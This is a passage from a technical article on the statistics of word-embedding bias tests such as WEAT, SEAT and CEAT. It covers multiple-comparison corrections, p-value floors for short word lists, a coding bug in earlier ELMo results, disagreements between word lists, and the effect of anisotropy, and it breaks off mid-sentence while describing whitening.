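In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared eleven strategies for handling multiple comparisons, including no correction, on simulated and real evaluations in which several systems answer the same questions. He recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure, a step-by-step refinement of the maximum-statistic method, for 30 or more items. For fewer items, he recommends Shaffer's procedure because resampling was unstable. The simplest methods, Holm's and Bonferroni's, performed almost the same on pass-or-fail data.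 Both had a family-wise error rate of 2.3%, and their power to single out the best system was 22% and 21%, respectively.

This advice applies only partly to word lists. Five of the ten standard lists have 12 or 16 target words, well below his limit for resampling corrections. Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using logical links between comparisons. For example, if system A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C. Any combination of word lists could be free of association, so they have no such links, and Shaffer's procedure reduces to Holm's for a WEAT battery.

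### Lists too short to pass a correction

A permutation test cannot give a p-value below one divided by the number of possible splits. WEAT 9 has six words per set and 924 possible splits, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/924, or .00108. With ten tests, a Bonferroni correction at the .01 level lowers the threshold to .001, which WEAT 9 cannot meet even if every mental disease word scores higher than every physical disease word. At the .05 level the threshold is .005, and WEAT 9 passes only if the real split ranks among the top four of the 924.

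| Lists | Possible splits | Smallest p-value | Largest family it can survive at .05 | At .01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT 9 | 924 | .00108 | 46 tests | 9 tests |
| WEAT 6, 7, 8, 10 | 12,870 | .000078 | 643 tests | 128 tests |
| WEAT 1 to 5, with 100,000 splits counted | Over 600 million | .00001 | 5,000 tests | 1,000 tests |

WEAT 9 has only 924 possible splits, so its exact p-value cannot be lower than 1/924, or about .0011. In a study that tests ten lists on seven models, Bonferroni's correction at the .05 level requires a p-value of about .0007 or less, which WEAT 9 cannot reach. A normal approximation could give WEAT 9 a p-value as low as .0005, but that number comes from the tail of a fitted curve, where the 924 splits provide no information.

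The floor explains an odd result in the 2019 study by May and colleagues. On GloVe, the single-word version of WEAT 6 had an effect size of 1.81 and was significant at .01, but not after their Holm correction. The sentence version had a slightly smaller effect, 1.74, and remained significant after the correction. So did much smaller effects, such as 0.42 for the sentence version of the flowers and insects test in ELMo.

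May, Wang and colleagues applied the Holm correction to their full results, not only to those selected for the paper. The instructions in their code repository, *sent bias*, list 46 tests for one of the models, and the paper's appendix describes 14 model variants. If they ran every test on every variant, the correction covered 644 tests, and Holm's first threshold was .01/644, or .000016. WEAT 6 has eight names per set, so its p-value cannot be lower than .000078, which is five times that threshold.

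Holm's threshold becomes more lenient after each success, but a p-value of .000078 passes only when no more than 128 hypotheses remain, so at least 516 of the 644 would have to pass first. Only 27 of the 98 results in the paper's selection passed. With 71 failures in about one-sixth of the results, the total number of failures is very unlikely to be 128 or fewer, so the exact size of the family hardly matters.

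The other short tests fit this explanation. Five rows in the published selection have eight items per set: the word version of WEAT 6 and four tests of stereotypes about women engineers. Across seven models, these rows contain 11 results significant at .01 before correction, none of which remain significant after it. WEAT 6 would have failed in this family whatever its effect size. If only ten lists had been tested, all on GloVe, it would have passed, with a p-value of about .0002 against a threshold of .001.

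The sentence version passed the correction because it has 64 sentences per set, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to .00001. But each name is counted eight times in those sentences, and the version that correctly counted each name once did not pass.

### An association on at least one list, or on at least two

A correction for multiple testing is used to identify which individual lists show an association. An auditor may instead want to know whether any list in the battery shows one, or whether more than one does. These questions need different tests, and an association detected in only one list can justify a yes to the first question while leaving the second unanswered.

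For at least one association, the simplest test takes the smallest p-value and multiplies it by the number of lists, as in Bonferroni's correction. Fisher's method uses all m p-values. It adds up their logarithms,

$$T=-2\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i$$

and compares T with a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, which T follows if there is no association on any list and the tests are independent. One very small p-value can make T large, but so can many moderately small ones.

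Benjamini and Heller developed the test for at least two, the partial conjunction test, in 2008. As *Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning* (2022) explains, its null hypothesis covers two situations, no real association and exactly one. A single association, however strong, must therefore not count as evidence for a second. Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in Partial Conjunction Testing*, summarise the solution: to test for at least u associations, ignore the u − 1 smallest p-values and combine the rest. With the p-values in ascending order, p₍₁₎ to p₍ₘ₎, Bogomolov (2021), in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, describes the general method, which gives these Bonferroni and Fisher versions:

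$$p_{\text{Bonferroni}}=(m-u+1)\,p_{(u)}$$

$$p_{\text{Fisher}}=\Pr\left[\chi^2_{2(m-u+1)}\geq -2\sum_{i=u}^{m}\ln p_{(i)}\right]$$

To test for an association in at least two of ten lists, the Bonferroni version multiplies the second-smallest p-value by nine. If only one list is significant at .05, the result is above .45, so this version cannot support a second association. The Fisher version can still support one because it combines the weak evidence from the other nine lists.

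Two batteries with one detection each show the difference. The first is the invented set above, and the second is the case from the previous section in which d is 0.45 on every list but only WEAT 3 is significant (p = .036).

| Test | One small p-value, the rest scattered | d = 0.45 on every list |
|---|---|---|
| At least one association, Bonferroni | .08 | .36 |
| At least one association, Fisher | .10 | .002 |
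| At least two associations, Bonferroni | .63 | .50 |
| At least two associations, Fisher | .40 | .005 |

The first battery looks more convincing after a Bonferroni correction, but the second looks more convincing under Fisher's method because all ten of its p-values are below .22. That would be very unlikely by chance if the tests were independent. The nine non-significant results in the second battery are therefore evidence for a broad association.

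The p-value of .005 overstates the evidence. WEAT 1 and 2 are positive controls, so the "at least two associations" could be just those for flowers and musical instruments. Without them, the Fisher version gives .028 for the eight social lists. The Fisher version also assumes that the lists are independent, but WEAT 5 and 8 largely repeat WEAT 4 and 7. Removing WEAT 5 and 8 as well raises the p-value to .059. Dror and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni version for dependent datasets, but in this example it has almost no chance of detecting anything.

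An auditor can also test for at least one association, then at least two, then at least three, until a result is no longer significant. The last number with a significant result is a lower confidence bound on how many lists have a real association, as Heller (2012) notes in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*. For RoBERTa's three race lists, the Fisher version gives p-values of .038 for at least one association and .19 for at least two. The bound is one, but even that is doubtful because WEAT 4 and 5 use the same names.

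### Audits with hundreds of comparisons

Searching for associations creates a harder problem than testing ten fixed lists, because the search selects the words that look most biased. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) accounts for this selection in its significance test. Its algorithm sorts first names into 12 groups and 30,000 common words into 64 categories by the similarity of their vectors. It then picks the three words in each category most strongly associated with each group of names. An ordinary permutation test on those words would almost always find a significant association, since the algorithm chose them for their high scores.

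They therefore rotated all the word vectors randomly while leaving the name vectors in place. A rotation preserves the similarities among the words and among the names, but destroys any relationship between the two. After each of 10,000 rotations, they repeated the selection from the start and recorded the new words' score. The p-value is the share of rotations that score at least as high as the real embedding. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg method at .05 to the hundreds of results. A crowdsourcing study found that the associations largely matched human stereotypes, which supports the procedure. The rotation test alone, however, only rules out a random alignment between names and words.

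Twelve groups and 64 categories give up to 768 p-values, so a single detection would need a p-value of .05/768 (.000065) or less. The smallest p-value possible with 10,000 rotations is about .0001, so the procedure could report two or more associations at that minimum but never just one.

It also helps to compare the number of detections with the number expected by chance. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, 2025) told four language models to answer exam questions as, for example, a woman, a Hispanic person or a refugee. They compared pairs of personas in 18 subjects, for a total of 720 tests. Five differences were significant, and two remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

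At the .05 level, 720 tests without any real difference should give about 36 false detections, far more than the five found. One reason is probably that Sorokovikova and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one persona gets right and the other gets wrong. In Arawjo's simulations with 100 questions, this test gave false detections in 2 to 3% of cases instead of 5%, and the rate falls further when the answers rarely differ. Two of the five differences remained significant after correction, but they are not strong evidence, because the correction accounted only for the pairs within each type of persona (sex, ethnicity or migrant status), not all 720 tests. Sorokovikova and colleagues describe the differences as negligible and mostly random.

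In their test of salary advice, by contrast, 111 of 400 comparisons between personas were significant, when about 20 would be expected by chance. Some of the 111 are probably false positives, and many comparisons share data, but chance cannot plausibly explain the whole set.

None of these corrections helps if the individual p-values are wrong. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *LLM GerryMandering* with an audit of how language models rate people who belong to two social groups at once. Many audits report a special bias against, say, Muslim women if the model's ratings of them differ from the average by more than its ratings of women or of Muslims do. Separate biases against women and against Muslims can add up to meet this criterion. The usual significance test adds to the problem because it shuffles all identities at random, so it tests whether identity has any effect,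 not whether the combination has an effect of its own.

They built synthetic datasets with 738 such subgroups in which the separate biases were real but no combination had an extra effect. The usual criterion and test flagged an average of 66.1 subgroups per dataset, all of them false. When they kept the criterion but replaced the shuffling with a method that preserved the separate biases, the average fell to 0.03. Their own measure, the distance from the sum of the separate effects, flagged an average of 0.09 subgroups. They combined this measure with a maximum-statistic correction based on 2,000 simulated datasets, but it still flagged at least one subgroup in 8.7% of datasets, and in 20% when they rounded the answers to a questionnaire scale.

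SEAT has a similar fault because it shuffles individual sentences. In the extreme case, where the real false-detection rate per list is 28% instead of 5%, the chance of at least one false detection on ten independent lists is 96%. A Bonferroni correction lowers the nominal level to .005, but the real rate per list is still 18%, and the chance of at least one false detection across the ten lists is 86%.

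## Why word lists for the same stereotype give different answers

A model can get different results on WEAT 3, 4 and 5, even though all three test whether European American names lie closer to pleasant words than African American names do. In the best-known example, May and colleagues tested ELMo by placing the words in template sentences and got p-values of 1 on WEAT 3, .97 on WEAT 4 and .0001 on WEAT 5.

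At first sight, this looks like a clear case of an association found in only one word list. The test for at least one association gives a p-value of .0003 with the Bonferroni method and .005 with Fisher's, while the test for at least two gives 1 with both.

But these tests count only associations in the expected direction, and ELMo's effect on WEAT 3 was in the opposite direction (d = −0.38). *Global Voices, Local Biases* (Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues, 2023), which adapts six of the standard lists to 24 languages, treats a negative effect with a p-value above .95 as a significant reverse association. By that rule, all three lists gave a significant result, two in one direction and one in the other. With two-sided p-values (about .00002, .06 and .0002), the Bonferroni test for at least two associations gives a p-value of .0004 instead of 1.

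All of these p-values are too small, because SEAT counts each sentence as a separate name. If each name appears in eight sentences and the templates make no difference, counting each name once gives p-values of about .94, .75 and .09. The results for WEAT 3 and WEAT 5 are still about two standard errors apart, which is borderline evidence of a difference between two lists that stood out only after the results were known.

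May and colleagues had expected the p-values to rise from WEAT 3 to WEAT 5, because the lists get shorter. The p-values rose in GloVe but fell in ELMo, including with single words (.95, .45 and .08). May and colleagues concluded that ELMo represents similar words in substantially different ways.

### The coding error in the ELMo results

There was a simpler problem. When Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reran the tests, they found a bug in the original code. The function that computes ELMo's vectors expects a list of words, but the code gave it each sentence as a single string of text. ELMo therefore processed "This is Adam." one character at a time, as if every letter were a word. Correcting the error changed the sentence-level results completely:

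| List | Published d | Corrected d |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT 1 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| WEAT 3 | −0.38 | 0.37 |
| WEAT 6 | −0.38 | 1.38 |
| WEAT 9 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

The bug caused the reversed racial association that looked borderline earlier. The corrected effect is 0.37, in the expected direction. It is significant at .01 if each sentence is counted as an observation, but the p-value is about .07 if the 32 names are counted instead.

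Husse and Spitz did not rerun WEAT 4 and 5. They assumed that results for WEAT 3 would carry over to the other two race lists, though the ELMo case had put this in doubt. Their study therefore does not show whether the three lists agree when ELMo is run correctly.

WEAT 4 and 5 contain the same names, so only the attribute words can explain why the p-value fell from .97 to .0001 in the faulty results. ELMo received those attribute words as strings of letters, and a spurious difference in spelling was enough to produce the apparent "racial bias", partly because the test expanded 16 names into many more sentences. The positive control's published effect with single words, −0.03 for flowers and insects, was also a sign of a problem.

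### Mathematics and science in BERT

The ELMo bug does not affect the other models, and some of those also gave conflicting results. WEAT 7 and 8 share most of their words, but May and colleagues got these sentence-level p-values:

| Model | WEAT 7 (math / arts) | WEAT 8 (science / arts) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | .00001 | .00001 |
| BERT | .00001 | .14 |
| GenSen | .12 | .001 |
| GPT | .89 | .0001 |

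BERT links men with mathematics more than with science. GPT shows the opposite pattern, and so does GenSen, a 2018 sentence encoder trained on several tasks at once, including translation. A general fact about English is therefore unlikely to explain the BERT result.

How much of the difference between the two lists needs explaining depends on how much information the sentence templates add. If every sentence counts as an independent observation, the lists differ by about 2.2 standard errors in BERT and 3.5 in GPT. If each word appears in eight sentences and the templates add no information, the differences shrink to 0.8 and 1.2 standard errors. The correct figures are somewhere between these, so the difference in BERT could well be noise, but the one in GPT is less likely to be.

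May and colleagues argued more broadly that the words in a set, such as the African American names or the pleasant words, do not form one coherent concept for these encoders, so we should not expect other names or pleasant words to give the same result. They offered two possible reasons: the templates may carry more meaning than intended, and cosine similarity may be a poor measure for sentence vectors.

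### Different attribute words

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* has the most extreme demonstration that attribute words matter. The paper compares "door" with "curtain", using one word for each gender:

| Attribute words A / B | Test statistic | d | Printed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| masculine / feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0 |
| girlish / boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | .5 |
| woman / man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0 |

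In the first row, "door" is more male than "curtain". In the last row it is more female.

The effect sizes are all 2 or −2 because d has no other possible value here. Call the scores of the two target words s₁ and s₂. The numerator of d is s₁ − s₂. The mean of two numbers lies halfway between them, so each score is half the gap away from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap:

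$$d=\frac{s_1-s_2}{|s_1-s_2|/2}=\pm 2$$

When each target set has only one word, the size of the gap between the two words' associations cancels out of the effect size. In the paper's comparison of "dog" and "cat", a test statistic of 0.001 still gives an effect size of 2. With the unbiased standard deviation, which the 2017 calculations used, the value is always 1.41 or −1.41. The paper states the result for one word in every set, but the proof needs only one target word per set, so adding attribute words would not change it.

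The paper is wrong to call the first and last results highly significant. Two target words can be split in only two ways, so no p-value can be below .5 when ties are counted. The negative effect in the second row means that "door" is closer to "boyish" than "curtain" is, which agrees with the first row, so the paper's label of "inconclusive" is also wrong. The disagreement is between "woman" and "man" on one side and the two pairs of adjectives on the other.

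A standard list averages over seven to 25 attribute words per set, so no single word can reverse it so easily. WEAT 4 and 5, which share their names, show how much the choice still matters. Gray, Milanova and Wu (2024), in *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models*, ran both lists on GloVe, BERT and two versions of BERT for scientific text:

| Model | WEAT 4 | WEAT 5 |
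|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.50 (p < .001) | 1.28 (p < .001) |
| BERT | 0.42 (p = .12) | 0.05 (p = .45) |
| SciBERT | 0.08 (p = .42) | 0.31 (p = .20) |
| BioBERT | 1.13 (p < .001) | 0.024 (p = .25) |

The last effect size is probably a misprint for 0.24, since an effect of 0.024 with 16 names would give a p-value near .47. Even if it is, BioBERT has a strong racial association on one list and little on the other. One possible reason is that BioBERT was trained on biomedical abstracts. The unpleasant words in WEAT 4 include "cancer", "sickness" and "death", which are technical terms in that literature, whereas WEAT 5 mostly uses general words such as "awful" and "nasty". Removing the medical words from WEAT 4 and running it again would test this explanation.

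Generic words can also miss a more specific stereotype. *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) compares European American men's names with Mexican American women's names in BERT. The association with pleasant and unpleasant words was very small, but the association with competence and incompetence words was medium-sized.

Two gender word lists can also give different results without contradicting each other, because they may test different stereotypes. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, combined the names from WEAT 6 with the pleasant and unpleasant words from WEAT 3. In GloVe, male names were strongly linked with careers (d = 1.81) and female names with pleasantness (d = −1.31).

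### Names, group terms and mislabelled sets

A researcher can represent men with names such as "John" and "Paul" or with general terms such as "man" and "he". May and colleagues found significant associations more often with names. Husse and Spitz made the same comparison on ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, which date from 2018 and 2019, and on small versions of OPT and BLOOM, two open models from 2022. All five are far behind current systems, so the results are mainly useful as evidence about the test.

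On WEAT 6, replacing names with group terms lowered the sentence-level effect from 1.05 to 0.18 in BERT and from 1.29 to 0.39 in OPT. This may be partly because the group terms include "brother", "son", "sister" and "daughter", which are family words in a test about family. Such words widen the spread of scores within both target sets, which lowers the effect size d even if the difference between men and women stays the same. This problem does not arise on a list of stereotypically male and female occupations, where the same terms gave an effect of 0.76 in BERT, compared with 0.48 for names, and both gave 1.29 in OPT.

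For race, BERT's effect on WEAT 3 went from 0.68 with names to −0.09 with group terms. But the group terms referred to national origins, such as "German American" and "Irish American" on one side and "Nigerian American" and "Egyptian American" on the other. Few of them are common ways of referring to Black or white Americans, so the near-zero result is weak evidence against a racial association. Names have a drawback too, because they also suggest a person's age, religion and class.

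A list's label can also be misleading. The "mental disease" words in WEAT 9 are "sad", "hopeless", "gloomy", "tearful", "miserable" and "depressed". Five of the six describe moods, while the comparison set contains words such as "influenza" and "cancer". Husse and Spitz wrote an alternative version with names of conditions, such as schizophrenia and epilepsy. With that version, the sentence-level effect in ELMo changed from 0.55 to −0.31.

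This matters for isolated detections because no other standard list covers illness. In Gray and colleagues' results for BERT, WEAT 9 was the only one of the eight social lists with a significant association (d = 1.21, p = .01). Its words support only the claim that BERT links sadness with impermanence more than it does physical illness, which may not be prejudice. They don't support the broader claim that BERT links mental illness with impermanence, though it would be natural to report the result that way.

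### Different templates and different vectors

The surrounding sentence can make an association appear or disappear. Guo and Caliskan (2020) give an example in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* using BERT, which can fill in a missing word. When the sentence was about what men or women excel in, BERT suggested "science" for men and "sports" for women. When it was about what a man or a woman is known for, BERT suggested "wit" for both.

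The researcher must also decide which vector to extract. May and colleagues used one vector for the whole sentence. Tan and Celis used the vector of the word within the sentence, because they suspected that sentence vectors mix in irrelevant material. In the smaller of their two BERT models, the effect on WEAT 6 was −0.49 for a name on its own, −0.74 for the whole sentence and 0.67 for the name within the sentence. On WEAT 8, the three effects were −0.23, 0.11 and 1.02. Tan and Celis recommend using both the sentence vector and the vector of the word within it, but a researcher who does so without a rule for choosing between them has two chances to find a significant result.

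Husse and Spitz varied these choices systematically. The table shows some of the larger changes they found, all with the model held constant.

| List and model | What changed | First d | Second d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT 1, OPT | Templates to Reddit comments | 1.37 | 0.29 |
| WEAT 3, OPT | Templates to Reddit comments | −0.21 | 0.45 |
| WEAT 6, BERT | Sentence vector to word vector | 1.05 | 0.47 |
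| WEAT 3, GPT-2 | Sentence vector to word vector | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| WEAT 3, OPT | First part to last part of each word | 0.15 | −0.48 |

The sign of the effect in the last row depends on how the test represents rare words, which these models break into pieces. Each piece has its own vector, and an unusual name may have several pieces. A test can use the first piece, the last piece or an average. Husse and Spitz concluded that this choice makes no apparent difference to which biases the tests detect. That may be true on the whole, despite the exception here.

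With sentence vectors, the flowers and insects test was the only one of the eight to give a significant association in all five models. With word vectors, even that test gave no significant association in BLOOM. Which associations were strongest also depended on the kind of vector. In BERT, the correlation between the two sets of results across the eight tests was −0.44, although eight data points are too few to establish that the true correlation is negative.

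Differences in software also contribute to the conflicting results. For BERT on WEAT 6, Husse and Spitz give the original sentence-level effect as −0.34 and their own as 1.05. This change of 1.39 is large for a scale that ends just below 2, although they describe the divergence for BERT as slight and suggest that cleaner templates and a different version of the model explain it.

Even a positive control can give opposite results in different studies. On WEAT 2, which should link musical instruments rather than weapons with pleasantness, Gray and colleagues found an effect of 0.96 in BERT. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) reports −0.83 for BERT on the same list, which would mean that BERT links weapons more closely with pleasantness. The survey calls this a significant bias, but it is better read as a sign of a measurement error. An association found on only one list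 in either set-up needs a second run with independent code before anyone looks for a social explanation.

### How consistent the words in a list are

If a list measures one concept, its words should give similar results. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with methods that psychologists use to evaluate questionnaires. The study trained word2vec and GloVe on two Reddit forums and on Wikipedia, 32 times for each combination of algorithm and text source, changing only the random starting point. It then scored words against 23 gender pairs, such as "father" and "mother".

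They measured three kinds of reliability:

- Test-retest reliability is the agreement between the 32 training runs. They measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all runs agree perfectly. Most words scored above 0.6, which they consider acceptable. Among the 10,000 most common English words, only 0.01% fell below 0.5, compared with 0.1% of the full vocabulary.
- Inter-rater consistency is the agreement between three formulas for gender bias: the difference in cosines that WEAT uses, a version that takes account of vector length, and one that counts male and female words among a word's 100 nearest neighbours. Agreement was generally low.
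- Internal consistency is the agreement between the words in one set. They measured it with Cronbach's alpha for the math, arts, science, career and family words of WEAT 6, 7 and 8. It was mostly above 0.7, the usual standard.

The first finding means that a different random start is rarely the reason two lists disagree in a static embedding, as long as the words are common. The low agreement in the second finding may come partly from differences in scale. Scores from the three formulas were highly correlated across words (0.84 to 0.92), so the formulas rank words similarly.

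Internal consistency bears most directly on the disagreement between word lists. Cronbach's alpha for a set of t words is

$$\alpha=\frac{t}{t-1}\cdot\frac{V-(v_1+\dots+v_t)}{V}$$

where v₁ to vₜ are the variances of the individual words' scores across the gender pairs, and V is the variance of the sum of all t scores. If the words are unrelated, the variance of the sum equals the sum of the variances, and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall together from one gender pair to the next, the variance of the sum is much larger and alpha approaches 1.

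A list can meet the 0.7 standard for alpha even when its words are only weakly correlated. If eight words have equal variance and an average correlation of r, alpha is 8r/(1 + 7r), which reaches 0.7 when r is about 0.23. Alpha also does not show whether the words have similar average scores. "Algebra" could lean male and "geometry" female while both scores change in the same way when the gender pair changes.

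The results varied with the training text. The family words were highly consistent on Wikipedia, but the math words were much less so. The math words were consistent on a forum about science but not on one about history. A WEAT 7 result from the history forum therefore depends more on which eight math words are on the list than one from the science forum does. The same may be true of models trained on mixed text, but Du and colleagues did not test contextual models.

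They also cite two studies of the gender words. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that using a different gender pair, or just a different form of a target word, such as a capitalised one, could change both the size and direction of a bias score. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 gender pairs from earlier research and found that the choice among them could greatly affect results. Du and colleagues add that singular pairs such as "boy" and "girl" are usually more stable between training runs than plurals.

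### Treating words as a sample

The psychologist Herbert Clark described the underlying statistical problem in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Language researchers routinely tested whether a result would hold for new participants but not whether it would hold for new words, yet they drew conclusions about nouns or verbs in general. Clark argued that words are a sample, just as participants are, and that significance tests have to account for variation in both.

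WEAT's permutation test allows for variation between the target words but holds the attribute words fixed. An auditor can test for variation between the attribute words by exchanging the roles of targets and attributes. Each attribute word then gets a score, its mean cosine with X minus its mean cosine with Y, and the permutation test reshuffles the attribute words. In the earlier toy example with flowers and insects, "love" and "peace" both score 0.30, "filth" scores −0.15 and "poison" scores −0.05. The difference between the two means is 0.40, the same as before. Exchanging the roles changes the p-value but never this difference, because both calculations average the same cosines in a different order.

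A result that passes both tests can still fail when both sets of words vary at once. Clark proposed a conservative formula for combining the two tests. In terms of z-scores, with z₁ for the target words and z₂ for the attribute words, it is

$$z_{\min}=\frac{z_1z_2}{\sqrt{z_1^2+z_2^2}}$$

If both z-scores are 2, each test alone gives a one-sided p-value of .023, but the combined z-score is only 1.41, with a p-value of .08. RoBERTa's result on WEAT 3 has a z-score of 1.93 for the names, so even a z-score of 3 for the attribute words would give a combined z-score of 1.62, with a p-value of .05. These figures are a rough guide because Clark developed the formula for analysis of variance, not permutation tests.

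Correcting for variation between words extends a conclusion only to words that resemble those on the list. Psychologists picked the standard words by hand, partly because they expected them to work, so it is unclear what larger set of words they represent. If every African American name on a list is rare in the training text, the correction does not remove the effect of that shared rarity.

### What CEAT samples and what it does not

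The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which Guo and Caliskan introduced, applies the idea of sampling to sentences. It replaces templates with comments from Reddit:

1. For every word on the list, draw one comment that contains it and take the word's vector from that comment.
2. Compute the usual effect size d from these vectors.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times with different comments.
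4. Combine the 10,000 effect sizes into a weighted average.

The weights come from a random-effects model, a method for combining studies whose true effects may differ. Each effect size dᵢ has the weight vᵢ, which is 1 divided by the sum of two variances, one within the draw and one between draws:

$$\text{combined effect}=\frac{\sum_i v_i d_i}{\sum_i v_i}$$

CEAT removes the dependence on a few artificial sentences. Guo and Caliskan found that context matters a great deal, as the spread of the 10,000 effects shows. They also found a significant combined effect on every test in every model, so CEAT might seem to solve the problem of isolated detections.

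However, even a very small average effect will almost always be significant. With eight words per set, d has a variance of about 0.25 under reshuffling. If the draws are treated as independent, the average of 10,000 of them has a standard error of about 0.005, so the threshold for significance at .05 is an effect of about 0.01. Doubling the variance to allow for differences between contexts raises the threshold only to 0.014. For an ordinary WEAT with the same eight words per set, it is 0.82.

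CEAT treats contexts as a sample but leaves the words fixed, which is the fallacy that Clark criticised. Its 10,000 draws use 10,000 sets of contexts but always the same names, so a tiny p-value shows only that the result would hold for the same words in other Reddit comments. In Husse and Spitz's results, even a gender effect of −0.02 in GPT-2 counted as significant. The only non-significant CEAT results were two gender tests in BLOOM, both with effects that rounded to 0.00.

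The combined effect also depends on technical choices. For BERT on WEAT 9, Guo and Caliskan reported 0.40, while Husse and Spitz reported 0.02. Husse and Spitz attribute such differences to the random choice of comments, but the standard error is too small for that to explain the gap. The more likely cause is that Guo and Caliskan used the last piece of each word, while Husse and Spitz averaged all the pieces. When Husse and Spitz also used the last piece, they got 0.32, and when they used the first piece, they got −0.23.

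### Removing words and drawing new ones

Removing one word at a time and recomputing d shows whether a list's result depends on one unusual word, but one word cannot produce a significant result by itself. If one word in X has a high score and all other target words have identical scores, a random split puts that word in X half the time, so p = .5 however high its score is. Raising its score also leaves d unchanged, because the standard deviation rises in proportion to the difference in means.

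A small group of words is enough, though. If k words in X share the same high score and all the rest are equal, the p-value is the probability that a random split puts all k in X:

| Words per target set | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | .10 | .038 | .013 |
| 16 | .11 | .051 | .022 |
| 32 | .12 | .057 | .026 |

On WEAT 3, five unusual names among the 32 European American ones can produce a p-value of .026, almost the same as RoBERTa's .027, even if the other 27 are indistinguishable from the African American names. An auditor should therefore look at the scores of individual names and check whether the highest-scoring ones share something besides race, such as also being common words or belonging to famous people.

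Removing a word also weakens the test. Going from eight words per set to seven raises the effect size needed for significance from 0.82 to 0.88, so a result can stop being significant even if d stays the same. The change in d is therefore more informative than the change in p. The check cannot show how other words would affect the result or reveal a fault that all the listed words share.

Mukherjee and colleagues report a gender association in German that was significant with words from Google Translate, but not when they used human translations and added gendered forms and further German words. Because these changes were made together, it is unclear which one made the difference. They recommend human translation, partly because it gave larger effects more often, but a larger effect does not show that a word list is more accurate.

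Gray and colleagues redrew the attribute words automatically. They pooled the two attribute sets, drew two new sets of two words each at random, and computed the effect size, d. They repeated this 100 times and used the standard deviation of the effect sizes as their measure of bias. In GloVe the measure was 0.96 for WEAT 4 and 0.98 for WEAT 5, closer together than the original effects of 1.50 and 1.28. In BioBERT the two lists still differed, at 0.78 and 0.47. Because a standard deviation is never negative, the measure also discards the direction of the association. A model that favoured African American names could get the same score as one that favoured European American names. The procedure also cannot show whether the original list was a poor choice, because all the words come from that list.

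For a convincing replication, the auditor needs to take words from another source, such as a birth register, and fix the rule for selecting them before seeing any results. The new list also needs to be long enough, since one with only eight names per set would often miss a real association. New words cannot correct errors elsewhere in the procedure. The faulty ELMo code, for example, would also have fed any new name to the model one letter at a time.

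## How the geometry of the embedding space creates and hides detections

Ono and colleagues sampled 2,000 GPT-2 vectors from Wikipedia text and found that the mean cosine between two randomly chosen vectors was 0.997, with a standard deviation of only 0.003. Unrelated words therefore look almost identical, and any difference between "love" and "filth" appears only around the third decimal place. This crowding of vectors into a narrow range of directions is called anisotropy.

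Anisotropy varies by layer and model. According to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), the average cosine between random words in GPT-2 is roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rises to almost 1 in the last layer. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six recent large models and reports about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most affected model.

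### Why a high average cosine is not enough to distort WEAT

If every cosine in a model rose by 0.9, no WEAT result would change, because the test only uses differences between cosines. Something similar holds when all vectors share a large common part. Let u be a word's deviation from that common part, measured relative to its length. When the deviations are small, the cosine between a target word w and an attribute word a is approximately

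$$\cos(w,a)\approx 1-\tfrac12|u_w|^2-\tfrac12|u_a|^2+u_w\cdot u_a$$

The term with only w is the same for pleasant and unpleasant words, so it drops out of the score s(w). The term with only a is the same for every target word, so it drops out of the difference between X and Y. Only the last term, the product of the two deviations, affects d.

Problems arise when the deviations are much larger in some directions than in others, because the large ones dominate the product. Suppose the deviations have two coordinates. The first reflects pleasantness, and the second reflects something irrelevant and has a standard deviation of 8 within each target set. Instruments have a pleasantness of 1 and weapons have a pleasantness of −1. On average, the pleasant attribute words are 2 units higher than the unpleasant ones on the first coordinate and, by chance, 0.5 units higher on the second. A target word's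 score is then proportional to 2 times its pleasantness plus 0.5 times its irrelevant coordinate.

| Invented case | Difference in mean scores | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No irrelevant coordinate | 4 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| Both sets have the same average on it | 4 | 4.5 | 0.89 |
| Weapons are 10 units higher on it | −1 | 4.0 | −0.25 |
| Two sets of names, equally pleasant, but X is 10 units higher on it | 5 | 4.7 | 1.06 |

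The same embedding space can therefore weaken one association, reverse another and make a third appear where none exists, depending on where each list's words happen to lie on the irrelevant coordinate.

Real models have such coordinates. In *VAST*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) found that eight of the 768 numbers in GPT-2's last-layer vectors make up more than 80% of a vector's length. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls such coordinates "rogue dimensions" and reports that they respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the mean cosine between two words in first position is above .99, compared with .623 for words elsewhere. This could affect names unequally, because a rare name may occur in only one or two of the sentences that Ono and colleagues average over. If it opens one of them, its position strongly influences the average.

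### What whitening does

Ono and colleagues correct for anisotropy with a transformation called ZCA whitening. They first compute the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction, from up to 100,000 samples of reference data. They then replace each word's vector x with

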